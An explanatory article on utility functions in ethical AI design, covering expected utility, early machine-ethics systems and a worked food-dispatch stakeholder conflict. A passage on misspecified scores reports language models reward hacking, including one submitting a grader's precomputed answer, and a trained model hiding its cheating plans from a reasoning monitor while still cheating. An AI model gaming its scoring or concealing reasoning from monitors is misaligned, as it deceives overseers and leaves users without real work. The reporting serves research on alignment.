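# Utility-based ethical frameworks for AI design and how they handle stakeholder conflict

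## What it means to build AI behaviour on a utility function

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for whatever someone prefers or judges better. The idea comes from economics and decision theory, and many proposals for ethical AI use it. Designers write or train such a function, then build the system to choose the action that scores highest. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, motivates the approach with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A robot may not harm a person or stand by while a person comes to harm, but the laws include no rule for cases where it must do one or the other. Assigning a number to each outcome provides an answer in every case. But designers have to decide how to assign those numbers, and a system's stakeholders, the people and groups whose interests its decisions affect, will often score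 the same outcomes differently.

### Expected utility

Actions seldom have certain results, so a system has to score gambles too. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the action, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the system takes that action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry without it has utility 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it gives 5 whether or not it rains, so the walker should take it.

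If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, which reverses the advice. The formula therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

Choices between gambles can provide the numbers for a utility function. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. She can have Bangkok for certain or enter a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

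In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions that a person's preferences must meet for her choices to maximise the expected value of a utility function. Completeness means that, of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them (having no view at all does not count as indifference). Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff would pay for each trade around the circle and end up with the city she started with and less money. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with fruit. A person who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identically weighted coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, because the chocolate is common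 to both. Continuity means that some mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one, so no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the many people who believe they would never risk their lives for $10 would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value always ranks options as that person does. People's actual preferences sometimes violate these conditions. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The two choices differ only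 in a 66% chance of a payout that is the same for both options, $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second. The preferences therefore violate independence, and no utility function over those sums of money fits both.

Even where a utility function fits, its zero point and unit are arbitrary. The traveller's scale could have put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, in which case Bangkok would get 4. Each new utility is four times the old one plus one, and the new function describes her equally well. Her utilities come entirely from comparisons among her own options, and adding a constant to every number or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change those comparisons. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. Ratios between differences in utility are meaningful, but a utility of 4 means nothing by itself and can't be compared with another person's 4. Two travellers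 can have identical utility functions even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option, so adding up several people's utilities requires a further step to calibrate them.

### Preference, well-being and reward

So far, utility has been a record of preference, so Cardiff has more of it because the traveller prefers Cardiff. Economists also use the word for well-being, or how good things are for a person, and the philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames this double use for some bad mistakes. For example, a parent may prefer dying to letting a child die. The parent's death then has the higher utility in the preference sense, though it is hardly better for the parent.

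Broome's less obvious case concerns risk. Suppose that the goodness of someone's day is the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. If von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measured her good, one hour for certain would be as good for her as a coin toss between two hours and none. Broome finds this unattractive, since the risk itself may make the gamble worse. The economist Kenneth Arrow had seen the underlying problem in 1951. If the utility scale is squared, the same person maximises the expected square root of her utility and makes the same choices as before, so we cannot tell from her choices which scale tracks her welfare. Another economist, John Harsanyi, thought that these utilities belong in ethics because they express how much importance people attach to their needs and interests. Broome replies that this argument depends on the meaning of a word, but allows that Harsanyi's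 work contains a better argument.

The distinction matters for AI because alignment methods commonly learn from people's choices. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They trace this habit to the economic theory that an observer can infer people's goals from their behaviour. A system that learns from choices learns, at best, what people prefer. Its designer still has to argue that satisfying those preferences would make people better off.

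A reward function gives a learning system a number for each step it takes, and training pushes the system to make the total as high as possible. The reward need not measure anyone's well-being. When DeepMind trained a program to play Atari games, for example, the reward was the game score.

Bowling and colleagues asked when a goal can take the form of reward at all. The four conditions above are enough for a utility function over whole histories of what the system sees and does. A trainer could then pay out, after each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history. The trouble is that the payment may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the system cannot in general compute it from its latest experience. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition. Putting the same event at the start of two possible futures must scale the strength of the preference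 between them by a factor γ that depends on that event alone. When it holds, the utility of a history equals the reward for its first step plus γ times the utility of the rest:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Taking turns is a simple goal that breaks this condition. Whether a van should go north or south next depends on where it went last, so no reward for the latest trip alone can capture the goal unless the designer includes earlier trips in what the system observes. In practice, the reward also has to convey the designer's preferences to the system, so a badly written one trains the system towards something the designer never wanted.

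### Utility without utilitarianism

A system can have a utility function without being utilitarian, despite the shared vocabulary. Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* defines utilitarianism as the moral view that people should bring about as much good as they can, and names Jeremy Bentham, in the eighteenth century, as the first to set it out clearly. In its usual form, the good is the sum of everyone's well-being. A utility function can instead score one firm's profits or obedience to a code.

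Designers can build rules into a utility function through their choice of what it scores. Suppose a delivery system can get the same crates to the same places either honestly or by lying to a driver. A function that depends only on the final state, which *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) writes as U(s′), gives both plans the same score. A function U(s, a, s′), which also depends on the starting state and the action, can give the dishonest plan a lower score. Hibbard proposes scoring each history by how many rules the system breaks in it and how serious they are, so the system can still choose an action when every available one breaks some rule.

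Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that a system that learns from reward reasons as a hedonistic act utilitarian does. On her account, both treat a signal that is not itself moral (reward for the system, pleasure for the utilitarian) as a guide to the good, and judge each act by how much of it will follow. Both do maximise, but utilitarians also hold that everybody's welfare counts, and nothing in the mathematics of reward puts everybody's welfare into the signal. Roff accepts that the design of the reward function decides which values the system serves. It is harder to dismiss her more practical warning that old objections to utilitarianism, such as harm to bystanders and unfair distribution, return as engineering problems in systems that maximise.

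Absolute prohibitions are hard to write as utilities. If a lie carries a penalty of 100 points, the system will lie whenever the benefit exceeds 100, and a larger penalty only raises that threshold. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) formalise the difficulty in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They suppose an outcome so unsafe that any chance of it, however small, makes an option worse than every safe option. No mixture containing that outcome can then be exactly as good as a middling safe option, so continuity fails, and a single number is no longer guaranteed to represent the system's preferences. Such a preference needs an ordered pair of numbers, with the system comparing the probability of safety first and using ordinary utility only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem with this kind of strict priority. Because a great many acts carry some tiny chance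 of killing an innocent person, the system would choose almost entirely by minute differences in risk. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) instead keeps the rules separate from the utility. Its method looks for the policy with the highest total reward among those that satisfy the norms.

### Two kinds of design

A consequentialist design ranks actions only by how good their expected outcomes are, as some of the earliest machine-ethics programs did. Hibbard describes an armed police robot that sees a hitman take aim at a victim. The hitman and the victim may each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine possible outcomes. Hibbard scores these from 0 (both dead) to 1 (both unhurt), giving more weight to the victim's fate. Under the assumed probabilities, shooting at the hitman has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire has 0.36,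 so the robot shoots. The scores do not depend on who fired, so the hitman's death counts the same whether the robot killed him or he died by accident.

A value-based design scores actions separately on named values, such as safety and equity, and then weighs or orders those scores. It usually rests on the view that several things matter in their own right and that none can be reduced to an amount of another. Separate scores also have a practical motive. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that training on human feedback treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste, and separate scores can keep the two apart. Value-based and utility-based designs are not sharply distinct, because under certain assumptions a weighted combination of several values is itself an ordinary utility function. Separate scores then mainly let people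 see how much equity the system gave up for speed.

### A case with three stakeholders

In a stakeholder conflict, every option the system could pick gives at least one stakeholder less than another option would have. This is a disagreement between people, which is different from one person being torn between speed and fairness.

The following example is invented, numbers included. An AI dispatcher sends out vans of donated food and can follow one of three policies. Shortest route serves whichever charities are closest. Need first sends food where the shortage is worst, which often means a long drive. Rotation has the charities take turns. The utilities are these:

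| Policy | Nearby charities | Remote charities | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Need first | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Rotation | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Nearby charities and drivers both prefer Shortest route to Rotation, and Rotation to Need first. Remote charities have the opposite order, so every group ranks Rotation second. With one vote per group, Shortest route would win, though it gives remote charities a score of only 1. Need first raises their score to 7 but lowers the other two groups to 4 each. No policy is worse than another for all three groups, so ruling any of them out requires an argument about whose loss matters more. The table gives no basis for that argument, or even for assuming that a driver's 8 is worth as much as a nearby charity's 8.

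Whoever builds the dispatcher has to take a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Choose what to score: outcomes alone, or actions against several values. If a charity goes without for three weeks while the total amount of food delivered stays the same, only some designs will register a problem.
2. Settle who the stakeholders are and learn what they prefer. The table has no column for the people who eat the food.
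3. Put the utilities on one scale, which takes an interpersonal comparison: a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another.
4. Pick an aggregation rule, meaning a procedure that turns many people's utilities or rankings into one collective choice.
5. Decide what protection the losing side gets, and find out whether anyone could do better by misreporting. A remote charity might exaggerate how badly Shortest route treats it.
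6. Test whether the finished system treats the stakeholders as its designer intended.

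## Designs that score outcomes

The builder of the food dispatcher first has to choose what to score, and the simplest choice is outcomes alone. The system lists the actions open to it and predicts what each might lead to, with probabilities. It scores every possible outcome for every person affected, using positive numbers for benefits and negative numbers for harms. Then it multiplies each score by its probability, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total:

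Score(A) = Σ_i Σ_o P_A(o) × u_i(o)

This extends the expected utility formula to several people, with u_i(o) as the utility of outcome o for person i.

Suppose an action has an 80% chance of giving one person a benefit scored at 5 and a 50% chance of causing another person a harm scored at −4, and that each person otherwise scores 0. The first person contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the second 0.5 × (−4) = −2, for a net score of 2. If doing nothing scores 0, the system acts. The score would also be 2 if one person faced both chances, and she might well accept the risk for the sake of the benefit. With two people, the one who bears the risk gets none of the benefit, but the score doesn't reflect this.

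This approach appeals to engineers partly because a computer can carry out most of these steps. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, the roboticist Alan Winfield argues that a robot can estimate consequences by simulating them, but that it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues.

### Three early systems

Jeremy, a program from 2005, followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism almost exactly and measured the good as pleasure minus displeasure. Anderson, Anderson and Armen describe their program in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). The user enters an action and the name of a person it affects, then picks one of five grades of pleasure, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three grades of likelihood. Jeremy converts the pleasure grade to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihood grade to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two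 numbers, adds up the products for everyone affected, and shows the action with the highest total, or all those tied for highest.

The user therefore predicts and scores the outcomes, and the program does the arithmetic. Anderson and colleagues thought an ideal version might follow the theory better than a person, since it would calculate strictly and impartially and consider every possible action. They may be right about the arithmetic, but the grades are very coarse. A ruined holiday and a crippling injury both count as −2 if the user rates both as very displeasurable. A one-in-a-million danger gets the same weight, 0.2, as a one-in-five danger.

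*Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory* (Van Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2017) describes a home robot that scores actions against Asimov's three laws, which require a robot to keep people from harm, obey orders and protect itself. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, illustrates the scoring with the example of someone ordering food. The robot looks up the person's state of health and the effects of the food in a stored table. It can carry out the order, refuse it or suggest something else. It scores each possible response from −5 to 5 on each law, adds the three scores and picks the response with the highest total.

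Asimov ranked the laws strictly, so a robot obeys an order only if doing so harms nobody. Adding up a score for each law doesn't preserve that ranking. A response that scores −5 on harm and 3 on each of the other two laws totals 1 and beats a refusal that scores 0 on all three. Whoever sets the values would have to choose ones that never allow this. The robot adds scores across laws, whereas Jeremy adds them across people, so the robot's design is already partly value-based.

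Both systems relied on people to say in advance what each action would lead to. The robot in Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, worked this out for itself with what they call a consequence engine, a simulator that plays forward each move the robot could make and its effects on everyone nearby. The engine scores the result for each of them on a scale of danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their first example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground:

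| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If every move leaves the person equally safe, the robot picks the move that is safest for itself. Otherwise it picks the move that is least dangerous for the person, which here means bumping into her before she reaches the hole. Adding the two columns would give the same answer, since Ahead right has the lowest total danger at 8. But if the collision were rated 6 for each of them, a robot that minimised the sum would stand still and let the person fall, because the fall totals 10 and the collision 12. Winfield and colleagues put the person's safety first whatever the danger to the robot, so their robot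 would still intervene.

They tested the idea with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Every half second the engine could simulate about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. Then the researchers added another robot to play a person who couldn't detect the hole and was heading straight for it. In every run, the ethical robot left its route and got in the way, and the other robot swerved to avoid a collision and missed the hole.

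With two robots in danger, the results were much worse. In 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explains that there was clearly time to save one. The robot would start towards one, notice the other and turn round, and by then it was too late to save either. He and his colleagues had deliberately left out any rule for breaking ties, partly because they thought ethicists should write it and partly because they wanted a balanced dilemma.

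Saving either robot is better than saving neither, so a system that scored whole plans would have had no trouble here. This system scored only its next move and chose again every half second, so it could abandon a rescue it had begun. A reader of the blog pointed to a remedy in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where robots settle an exact tie at random and then stick to the choice.

Louise Dennis and colleagues later examined the consequence engine with model checking, a method that checks every possible run of a program's model. According to Zhong and colleagues, Dennis's team proved that the robot picks a move it predicts will end with the person in the hole only when it predicts that every other move will end that way too. The proof covers how the robot chooses based on its predictions, but not whether those predictions are right.

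### How common the design is

Two surveys give different impressions of how common such systems are. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight databases and found 48 ethical machines, some built and some only described. They classified nine as purely consequentialist and fifteen as based on rules or duties, while about a quarter of the 48 mixed theories. Zhong and colleagues (2025) call consequentialism a "popular, if not the most popular" choice in the field, which they attribute to how easily designers can modify it. However, their table of examples includes about 20 rule-based works and 8 consequence-based ones.

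Some of this depends on how systems are labelled. A robot that scores the predicted effects of its actions against Asimov's laws can be called consequentialist for how it decides or rule-based for where its standards come from. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify a later robot of Winfield's as consequentialist, while Zhong and colleagues list it under rules when discussing sources of guidance and under utility when discussing decisions. Scoring outcomes is clearly one of the two main approaches, but the lists don't support calling it the most common.

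Nearly all the consequentialist systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues found are act utilitarian, meaning they calculate total utility separately for each act. Zhong and colleagues describe several alternatives. Rule-utilitarian systems apply the general rule that would do the most good if everybody followed it. Other systems permit an action only if its benefits outweigh its costs, or rule out actions that have only bad consequences. The Pareto principle permits an action if no alternative has more good consequences or fewer bad ones. Under the principle of least bad consequence, a system that has only bad options chooses the least harmful one.

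These variants can favour different policies for the food dispatcher. The three groups' utilities add up to 18 for Shortest route, 17 for Rotation and 15 for Need first, so an act-utilitarian dispatcher would follow Shortest route. This holds only if the groups' numbers are comparable, which a later section discusses. The Pareto principle permits all three policies, because switching from any one to another makes some group worse off. If a low score counts as a harm, the principle of least bad consequence favours Need first, where no group falls below 4.

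Many of these projects devote little work to determining the utilities they use. Zhong and colleagues give no count for the whole field, but they name three works, by Berreby and colleagues (2017), Lindner and colleagues (2020) and Limarga and colleagues (2024), that use utilities without specifying how to determine them. Other projects use the number of deaths or some measure of health, often in life-or-death dilemmas that researchers chose for their lack of ambiguity. Decisions about where to send donated food would rarely be that clear.

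A designer's choice of unit, even a sensible one, can decide a question the designer didn't mean to decide. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to combine length of life with quality of health, and warn that a different measure may give a different answer. For instance, saving two people aged 90 is better than saving one person aged 20 if the unit is lives, but almost certainly worse if it is years of healthy life. They also point out that consequences are hard to trace, that adding utilities may be inappropriate even when each one is correct, and that the calculation can take too long to be useful.

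Testing might expose bad numbers, but little testing has been done. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no evaluation of Jeremy or of the food-ordering robot. Nearly half of the systems covered by Zhong and colleagues that start from a stated theory also had no evaluation.

### When the numbers are wrong

A designer who writes a utility function by hand will usually leave something out. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) model the effects of such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which all draw on the same limited resources, but the system is scored on only some of them.

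Suppose the dispatcher has ten staff hours a day to divide between loading food and checking that it is still fresh. Each extra hour on either task helps less than the hour before, so let the true benefit be the square root of the loading hours plus the square root of the checking hours. The designer's score counts only loading. If the day starts with two hours of loading and eight of checking, the true benefit is √2 + √8, or about 4.24. As the dispatcher moves hours into loading, the score and the true benefit rise together until each task has five hours, when the true benefit is about 4.47. More loading then lowers the true benefit but still raises the score, so the dispatcher continues until all ten hours go to loading. The true benefit is then √10, or about 3.16, which is lower than at the start.

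Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this. If a person always wants more of each attribute, and increasing any attribute always uses more resources, a system that keeps optimising an incomplete score will push every omitted attribute as low as it can go, because the resources used for that attribute could raise the score instead. They also identified conditions under which the person's overall utility falls without limit.

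The result depends on the attributes competing. If checking food took no time away from loading it, leaving freshness out of the score would do no harm. The result also depends on the system optimising for long enough. In the invented case, a dispatcher that stopped at five hours of each would have done very well. The failure is therefore easy to miss, because the incomplete score could work in a short trial. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The system can try to leave alone whatever its score leaves out, or people can keep revising the score as they see the results. The first remedy requires the system to track things that nobody listed, which may be about as hard as listing them.

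A score can also include the right thing but measure it badly. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from the United States, where health systems use software to pick patients for programmes that provide extra care to people with complex needs. The researchers studied one widely used product at a large hospital, with data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The software's makers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, because they reasoned that sicker people cost more.

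The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. The software didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to care. The software therefore tended to score Black patients as healthier than white patients who were equally ill.

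Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically considered from 17.7% to 46.5%. Working with the manufacturer, they changed the target from cost alone to a combination of cost and health, while changing little else about the software. This cut the excess of illness among Black patients by 84%. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem because the software predicted cost well. Finding it required comparing the scores with a separate measure of health for each group.

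The programme had limited places, so the choice of measure also settled a conflict between stakeholders without anyone openly deciding it. The same could happen with the food dispatcher if its designer measured need by how much food each charity had requested, because a remote charity that had given up asking would seem to need very little.

More capable systems make such mistakes more serious. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that the growing autonomy of AI was one of the main reasons researchers gave for worrying about alignment. An agent that can do more, in more kinds of situation, is harder to keep aligned and can cause more damage when it fails. They also discuss the risk Eliezer Yudkowsky calls unforeseen instantiation, in which an agent satisfies its goal in a way that never occurred to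 people, because they can't foresee every situation it will meet.

Tests in 2025 found many examples of language models exploiting the way they were scored. Developers often train models to write software using a simple hand-written score, such as whether the code passes a set of tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to write a faster program but instead found the answer that the grading code had already calculated and submitted that. On a wider set of software tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought this was probably because the research tasks let the model see how the scoring worked. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered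 no every time, so the problem in these cases was not that it had misunderstood the request.

Subtracting points for cheating can teach a model to hide it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks while another model read its written reasoning and penalised any plan to cheat. With enough training, the model stopped writing down such plans but went on cheating. The penalty applied to the written plans, so it was another proxy, and the model learned to satisfy it as it had satisfied the tests, without doing what the designers wanted.

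In Jeremy, a wrong number led to bad advice that the user could ignore. In these experiments, an agent trained to raise its score searches for anything that raises it, including actions its designer would have ruled out but didn't think of. Some designers therefore try to learn utilities from people instead of writing them by hand, but this creates other problems.

### Sacrificing one person for many

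Even if the designer gets every number right, a system that adds up utilities may harm one person badly to help several others. Anderson and colleagues raise this objection to their own program, Jeremy. They write that one could construct a case in which the theory behind Jeremy permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, and most ethicists would reject a theory that allows this. The objection applies even if every life counts the same, because killing one person to save five is still a net gain of four lives.

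Weighting outcomes by probability makes the problem worse. If killing one person gives a chance p of saving all five others, the expected gain is 5p − 1 lives, which is positive whenever p is above 20%. A system that maximized expected lives saved would therefore kill one person for certain to get a 25% chance of saving the five.

Few systems will face that choice, but milder versions are common. In the dispatcher's case, Shortest route has the highest total, 18, but leaves the remote charities with only 1. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips mentions one possible repair, which is to give extra weight to people who are worse off. If the remote charities count double, Need first gets 4 + 2 × 7 + 4 = 22, Rotation gets 20 and Shortest route gets 19. At a weight of 1.5, all three policies tie at 18.5. Shortest route wins below that weight and Need first wins above it, so Rotation never wins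 outright.

Extra weight works well for milder conflicts like this one, if the stakeholders can agree on how much to give. It offers much less protection to the person whose death would save five, because her life would have to count more than five times as much as each of theirs. A larger weight, like a larger penalty for lying, only raises the benefit needed to justify the act, so an absolute ban needs something else.

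Rule utilitarians reply that the system should compare rules. If doctors killed a patient whenever the organs could save five others, people would stay away from hospitals, and total welfare would probably be lower than under a rule against killing patients. This reasoning suits software better than people, who decide one case at a time, because a company that installs the same program in a thousand hospitals is choosing a rule for all of them.

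The protection still depends on how well the system predicts what would happen if everyone followed each rule, which is harder than predicting the effects of one act. Someone can also propose a rule with a convenient exception, such as "never kill a patient unless nobody will find out", and the argument about people avoiding hospitals doesn't apply to it. A designer can prevent this by considering only simple rules, but simple rules sometimes give bad results. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a rule against stealing, which forbids stealing food even for a starving child.

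Few designers have tried rule utilitarianism. Tolmeijer and colleagues single out a health-care system by Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn (2012) as rule utilitarian. It gives weights to three duties (respecting a patient's autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm) and is designed to maximise everyone's total utility. This seems rather different from the philosophers' version, which chooses the rule with the best general effects, so we can learn little from the system about how well that version would work in practice.

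The other main reply is to combine utilities with duties. Anderson and colleagues did this after Jeremy, drawing on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. On this view, the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help, which explains why it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Jeremy could not represent this difference because it counted a harm done and a benefit missed in the same way.

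Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty takes priority in a given case and told people to use their intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that this would let people justify whatever they wanted to do by declaring the convenient duty the most important. They set out to learn the priorities from cases on which ethicists agree, which amounts to scoring actions against several values.

A simpler arrangement puts the duties first and uses utility to choose among the actions they leave open. The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues includes seven mixed systems with a fixed order, and six of them give duties priority over consequences. One, by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues (2008), first checks whether a case involves a sacred value, something people refuse to trade, and compares utilities only if it doesn't. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that it isn't always obvious when such a system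 should switch from one theory to the other. A designer also has to decide how likely a violation must be before the duty applies.

Some of these systems use the doctrine of double effect, which makes finer distinctions than a ban on causing harm. In the simplified form that Zhong and colleagues give, an action with both good and bad effects is acceptable if nobody intends the harm, the harm isn't the means to the benefit, and the benefit is much greater. Turning a runaway vehicle away from five people and towards one could pass this test. Killing a patient to give their organs to five others fails, because the death is the means of saving them. A score for the final outcome would be the same in both cases, since one person dies and five live. To apply the doctrine, the system needs a model of how each effect comes about and some account of what counts as its intention.

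Duties protect people best when the wrong is a recognisable act, such as killing, deceiving or stealing. They do much less for the remote charities. A dispatcher that follows Shortest route attacks nobody and breaks no promise, so it could obey a long list of prohibitions and still leave the remote charities' score at 1. Protecting them would take extra weight of the kind Gips describes, or a welfare floor, which sets a minimum the system must secure for every group before it adds anything up.

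## Designs that score actions against several values

A designer who thinks neglecting the remote charities is bad in itself can give the dispatcher one score for efficiency and another for equity. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) propose this approach in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* for systems that learn from reward, because a single reward may align a system poorly when values or stakeholders conflict. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the system receives a separate reward for each objective at every step. The designer then has to decide how the system should choose when an action helps one objective and harms another.

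### The two parts of a value system

A value system combines a person's interpretation of what each value requires with the importance they give it. People can agree about one and differ over the other. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of respect at a funeral, which calls for black clothes in Western cultures and white ones in Asian cultures, so two mourners who both put respect first could dress differently. Similarly, the food charities might all care most about equity, but some might take it to mean equal deliveries to each charity and others equal food for each hungry person.

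Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give each part a formula. Let τ be a course of action, meaning a sequence of situations s and the actions a that the system takes in them. How well τ serves a value v is the sum of the rewards for that value along the way:

A_v(τ) = Σ_t R_v(s_t, a_t)

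They call the full set of these scores, with one for each value, a grounding. Person j's overall score for the same course of action is a weighted sum:

A_j(τ) = Σ_v w_j(v) × A_v(τ)

Here w_j(v) is the importance of value v to person j. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Two people who share a grounding can still rank the same options differently if their weights differ.

For the food dispatcher, suppose the three policies have the following invented scores for efficiency and equity. The earlier table showed how well each policy served each group of stakeholders, whereas this one shows how well it serves each value. The last three columns give the weighted sum at three different efficiency weights, with the rest of the weight on equity:

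| Policy | Efficiency | Equity | Sum at 0.2 | Sum at 0.5 | Sum at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 9 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Need first | 3 | 9 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Rotation | 7 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

### Weighted sums

If w is the efficiency weight, the totals are 2 + 7w for Shortest route, 9 − 6w for Need first and 6 + w for Rotation. Need first wins if w is below 0.43, Rotation wins between 0.43 and 0.67, and Shortest route wins above 0.67. Rotation wins over a fairly wide range because it does quite well on both values. When the dispatcher added up the groups' utilities instead, extra weight for the remote charities could never make Rotation win outright.

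Weighted sums are popular partly because they are easy to use in training. Weighting each value's total reward gives the same result as weighting the rewards at each step and adding them up. A designer can therefore combine the rewards into one, Σ_v w(v) × R_v(s, a), and use any ordinary learning algorithm.

However, the weights mean little until the designer fixes the scale for each value's scores. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) points out that moral objectives typically have no common scale, so a combined reward depends on the units of each. If the designer multiplied every equity score by ten, Need first would win even at an efficiency weight of 0.8, although nobody's view of how much equity matters had changed. It would score 20.4, against 17.6 for Rotation and 11.2 for Shortest route.

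A weighted sum can also exclude a reasonable option, whatever the weights. Suppose Rotation scored 6 for efficiency and 5 for equity. No policy beats it on both values, since Shortest route is worse on equity and Need first is worse on efficiency. Yet Rotation never has the highest total, because Need first scores higher whenever the efficiency weight is below 0.57, and Shortest route scores higher whenever that weight is above 0.5.

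One defence of weighted sums is that the dispatcher could do better than this Rotation policy by alternating between Shortest route and Need first. If it followed each in half the weeks, it would average 6 for efficiency and 5.5 for equity. This is a good reply if the scores average out over time. It is less convincing if a remote charity gets almost nothing every other week, because the charity may not consider that equitable. Alternating is also impossible for one-time decisions, such as where to build a depot.

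A designer who wants to keep such options can set a minimum for one value and maximise another, as Ghasemi and Crowley also mention. If equity must be at least 5, only Need first and Rotation qualify, and the dispatcher picks Rotation because it is more efficient. The designer then has to justify the minimum instead of the weights, and a minimum may be easier to discuss with stakeholders.

The sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from a ranking of courses of action by how well they serve a value, and any scores in the right order represent that ranking. But if Rotation's equity score fell from 6 to 3 while its efficiency score stayed at 7, it would still rank between the other two policies on equity, and no weights would select it. A designer therefore needs more than a ranking to use a weighted sum.

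### Putting one value first

With a strict priority order, the system compares options on the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier systems that represent a value system as an ordered list, including one that selects social norms. If equity ranks highest, the food dispatcher follows Need first; if efficiency does, it follows Shortest route. It never follows Rotation, which is second best on both values.

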